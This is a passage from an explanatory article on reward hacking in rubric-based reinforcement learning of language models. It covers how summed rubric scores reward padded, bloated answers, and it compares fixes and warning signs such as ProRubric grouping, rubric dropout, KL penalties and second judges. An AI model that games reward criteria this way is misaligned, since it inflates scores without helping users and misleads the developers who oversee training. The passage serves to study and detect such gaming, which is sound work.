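The researchers tripled the weight of every criterion they had tagged as critical, about 14% of all criteria. They set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and gave criteria concerning needless tests a weight of −1. If the original weights were roughly equal, these changes raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from about 14% to 38%. The table compares the result with other changes to training that kept the plain sum.

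| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

The new weights made no measurable difference. They changed how much each criterion was worth, but an extra mention still raised the reward, and no criterion penalised burying the decision. GRPO may also have weakened the effect of the change on criteria that all eight sampled answers passed or all failed. The researchers tested only one set of weights, but it was a reasonable set, and a developer relying on judgement might well have chosen a similar one.

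A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but erased two thirds of the gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning.

They also conclude that length isn't the cause, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In the reinforcement learning runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, every policy that scored above 45 for appropriateness wrote fewer than 5,000 characters on average. Length could therefore explain part of the drop in appropriateness from the untrained model, though it can't explain all the differences between rewards.

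Fine-tuning the model on answers from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Using the rubric to select training answers was evidently harmless here, but the damage appeared when the policy could search for whatever raised the score.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what happens next. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response meets a desirable criterion or avoids an undesirable one, and 0 otherwise. Write $G_k$ for the criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ for the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward is then

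$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The value of meeting one criterion now depends on how likely the policy is to meet the others in its group. With three criteria that each have a weight of 1 and that the policy meets independently, going from certainly missing the first to certainly meeting it always adds 1 point to the expected reward in a plain sum. In a group, it adds 3 points times the chance of meeting both of the others. That is 0.03 points if each of those chances is 0.1, and 2.43 of the group's 3 points if each is 0.9.

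Grouping also corrects the longer rubric for the locked-out user, which gave 14 points to a detailed reply with lock-picking instructions and 12 to a safe but less detailed one. Suppose the lawful way back in, the proof of residence and the absence of instructions form one group worth 12 points, and the locksmith's price and the call to the landlord form another worth 6. The safe reply still earns 12, but the reply with instructions loses the whole first group and earns 6.

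A language model sorts the criteria into groups once, before training. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The table compares ProRubric with two simpler changes that don't reword the criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
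| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric | **36.8** | **35.0** |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness and also raised coverage, but it remained 17 points below the untrained model. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 with ProRubric, 29.5 with the plain sum, and 62.5 untrained.

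Requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem essential. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did a single overall score for the unchanged checklist, which needs no grouping. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

High scores in some groups can still offset a failure in another. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that doesn't recommend urgent care loses the first group's 59 points but can still earn 75% of the reward. In the edit test, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, perhaps because the small model rarely completed a group and so had few points to lose.

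Grouping criteria also makes the judge's task harder. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the largest source of false credits was compound criteria that a response only partly satisfied, and every ProRubric group is a compound criterion. Their strong judge made this mistake much less often, so a developer who groups criteria has more reason to pay for a good judge.

### Incomplete criteria or additive scoring

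Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the verdicts. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points, which is good evidence that adding up the verdicts contributes to the loss.

But another experiment in the same paper supports the first explanation almost equally well. The researchers kept the plain sum and added one criterion to every rubric: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose 8.2 points, from 26.0 to 34.2. ProRubric reached 43.1 with the same criterion added. The two fixes together recovered about 60% of the loss, so they address mostly different parts of the problem.

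The new criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, depending on the rubric. A large weight can evidently help when the term measures what is going wrong. However, the experiment overstates how well this fix works, because the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. As the training judge applied it, the criterion also worked mostly as a penalty on padding. The judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after the researchers added more rubric items to them, and only 57% after they deleted the key sentence.

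The other fixes may also have filled gaps in the rubric. When the judge gave one overall score using the unchanged checklist, a needless, risky test lowered the score by 4.5 points, though the researchers say no criterion forbade it, so the judge must have used standards that weren't on the list. ProRubric's failure clauses add such standards explicitly. Grouping the original criteria best isolates the effect of summing the scores, and it recovered a little under a third of the loss.

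Results outside medicine make it harder to attribute the problem to the summed reward alone. To compare fields, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Preferred untrained, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preferred untrained, GPT-5.6-luna |
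|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | **+16.0** | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0% | 1% |

The plain sum rewarded extra material in all four fields, yet the writing model improved. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the model may work the material into the text instead of appending it. In science, the two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers, apparently because one gave more weight to completeness than to focus. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most about 3 of the 11 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

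Both explanations are probably needed. The sum rewards easy additions, and the criteria that would penalize them are missing. In writing, the additions seem to do less harm, so neither fault matters much. The evidence comes from two small models and from judges that are language models, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians matched one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of agreement). On questions that ask for a survey of research, where breadth is the aim, ProRubric scored slightly below the plain sum.

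### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric, usually 30% to 50%, at every training step, without otherwise changing the criteria or how they combine. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning points every time.

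The training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. In ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model on medicine, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

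Dropout hardly changed the peak scores but made the declines smaller. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

Before GRPO rescales the advantages, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies every response's average advantage by $1-f$. On average the policy therefore has the same incentives as before and only the noise changes, which may explain why the effect is limited. Suppose two responses each beat the group's average by 8 points, one through a single heavy criterion and the other through 1 point on each of eight criteria. If each criterion is dropped with probability one half, both lead by 4 points on average, but the standard deviation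 of the lead is 4 for the first and 1.4 for the second. Training therefore reinforces the broadly better response more steadily. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established result.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them overlap. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and block dropout gave better results in both fields and at every model size.

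The team also tested the opposite method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differ most. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The researchers suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. If so, any method that weights rewards by their spread would carry the same risk. Like most of this evidence, the result comes from one run per setting.

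### Signs that a model is exploiting a term

The total reward is the least useful curve to watch, because it rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits a weakness. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the total reward under the weak judge was highest at or near the last check in both fields, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Separate curves for each term are more informative. It is a warning sign if scores rise on criteria that check whether an answer includes something, while accuracy scores stay flat and answers get longer. Another is one criterion rising on every kind of prompt at once. Developers could set a target level for each reward so that training doesn't push a score past the point where it is useful, but they would still have to find that point.

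Criteria kept out of training can reveal declines that the total reward hides, provided they measure something different from the training criteria. The physicians' criteria did this for medical answers, where a second list of facts to mention would have shown only improvement. The check has to start early, because when the ProRubric team repeated its training and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness under the plain sum had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

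A second judge's scores are useful mainly for their trend. If they fall while the training judge's scores rise, that is a warning, whereas a constant gap is harmless and only shows that the second judge is stricter. The stronger judge in the dropout study costs about twenty times as much, so a developer would use it on a few hundred responses at intervals. The stronger judge should also compare some answers without the rubric, because grading with the rubric can't detect what the rubric omits. If two judges disagree as sharply as they did in science, people need to read the answers.

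Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel's scores also depended on the rubric, so the signal can't reveal criteria missing from it.

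These warning signs are easiest to test when researchers know in advance what the policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biases the judge, for example toward responses that praise themselves, and records the clean and biased scores separately. Exploitation starts where the two scores diverge, so researchers can check whether a detector that uses only the training logs finds that point.

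Scoring edited answers is the easiest check and the only one here that works before any training. For the locked-out user, a developer could take a good reply and remove the mention of a locksmith, add the lock-picking instructions, or pad it with general advice about home security. The first two edits should clearly lower the reward, and the third shouldn't raise it. If the reward fails any of these tests, the developer should fix the criterion or the judge before adjusting any weights.
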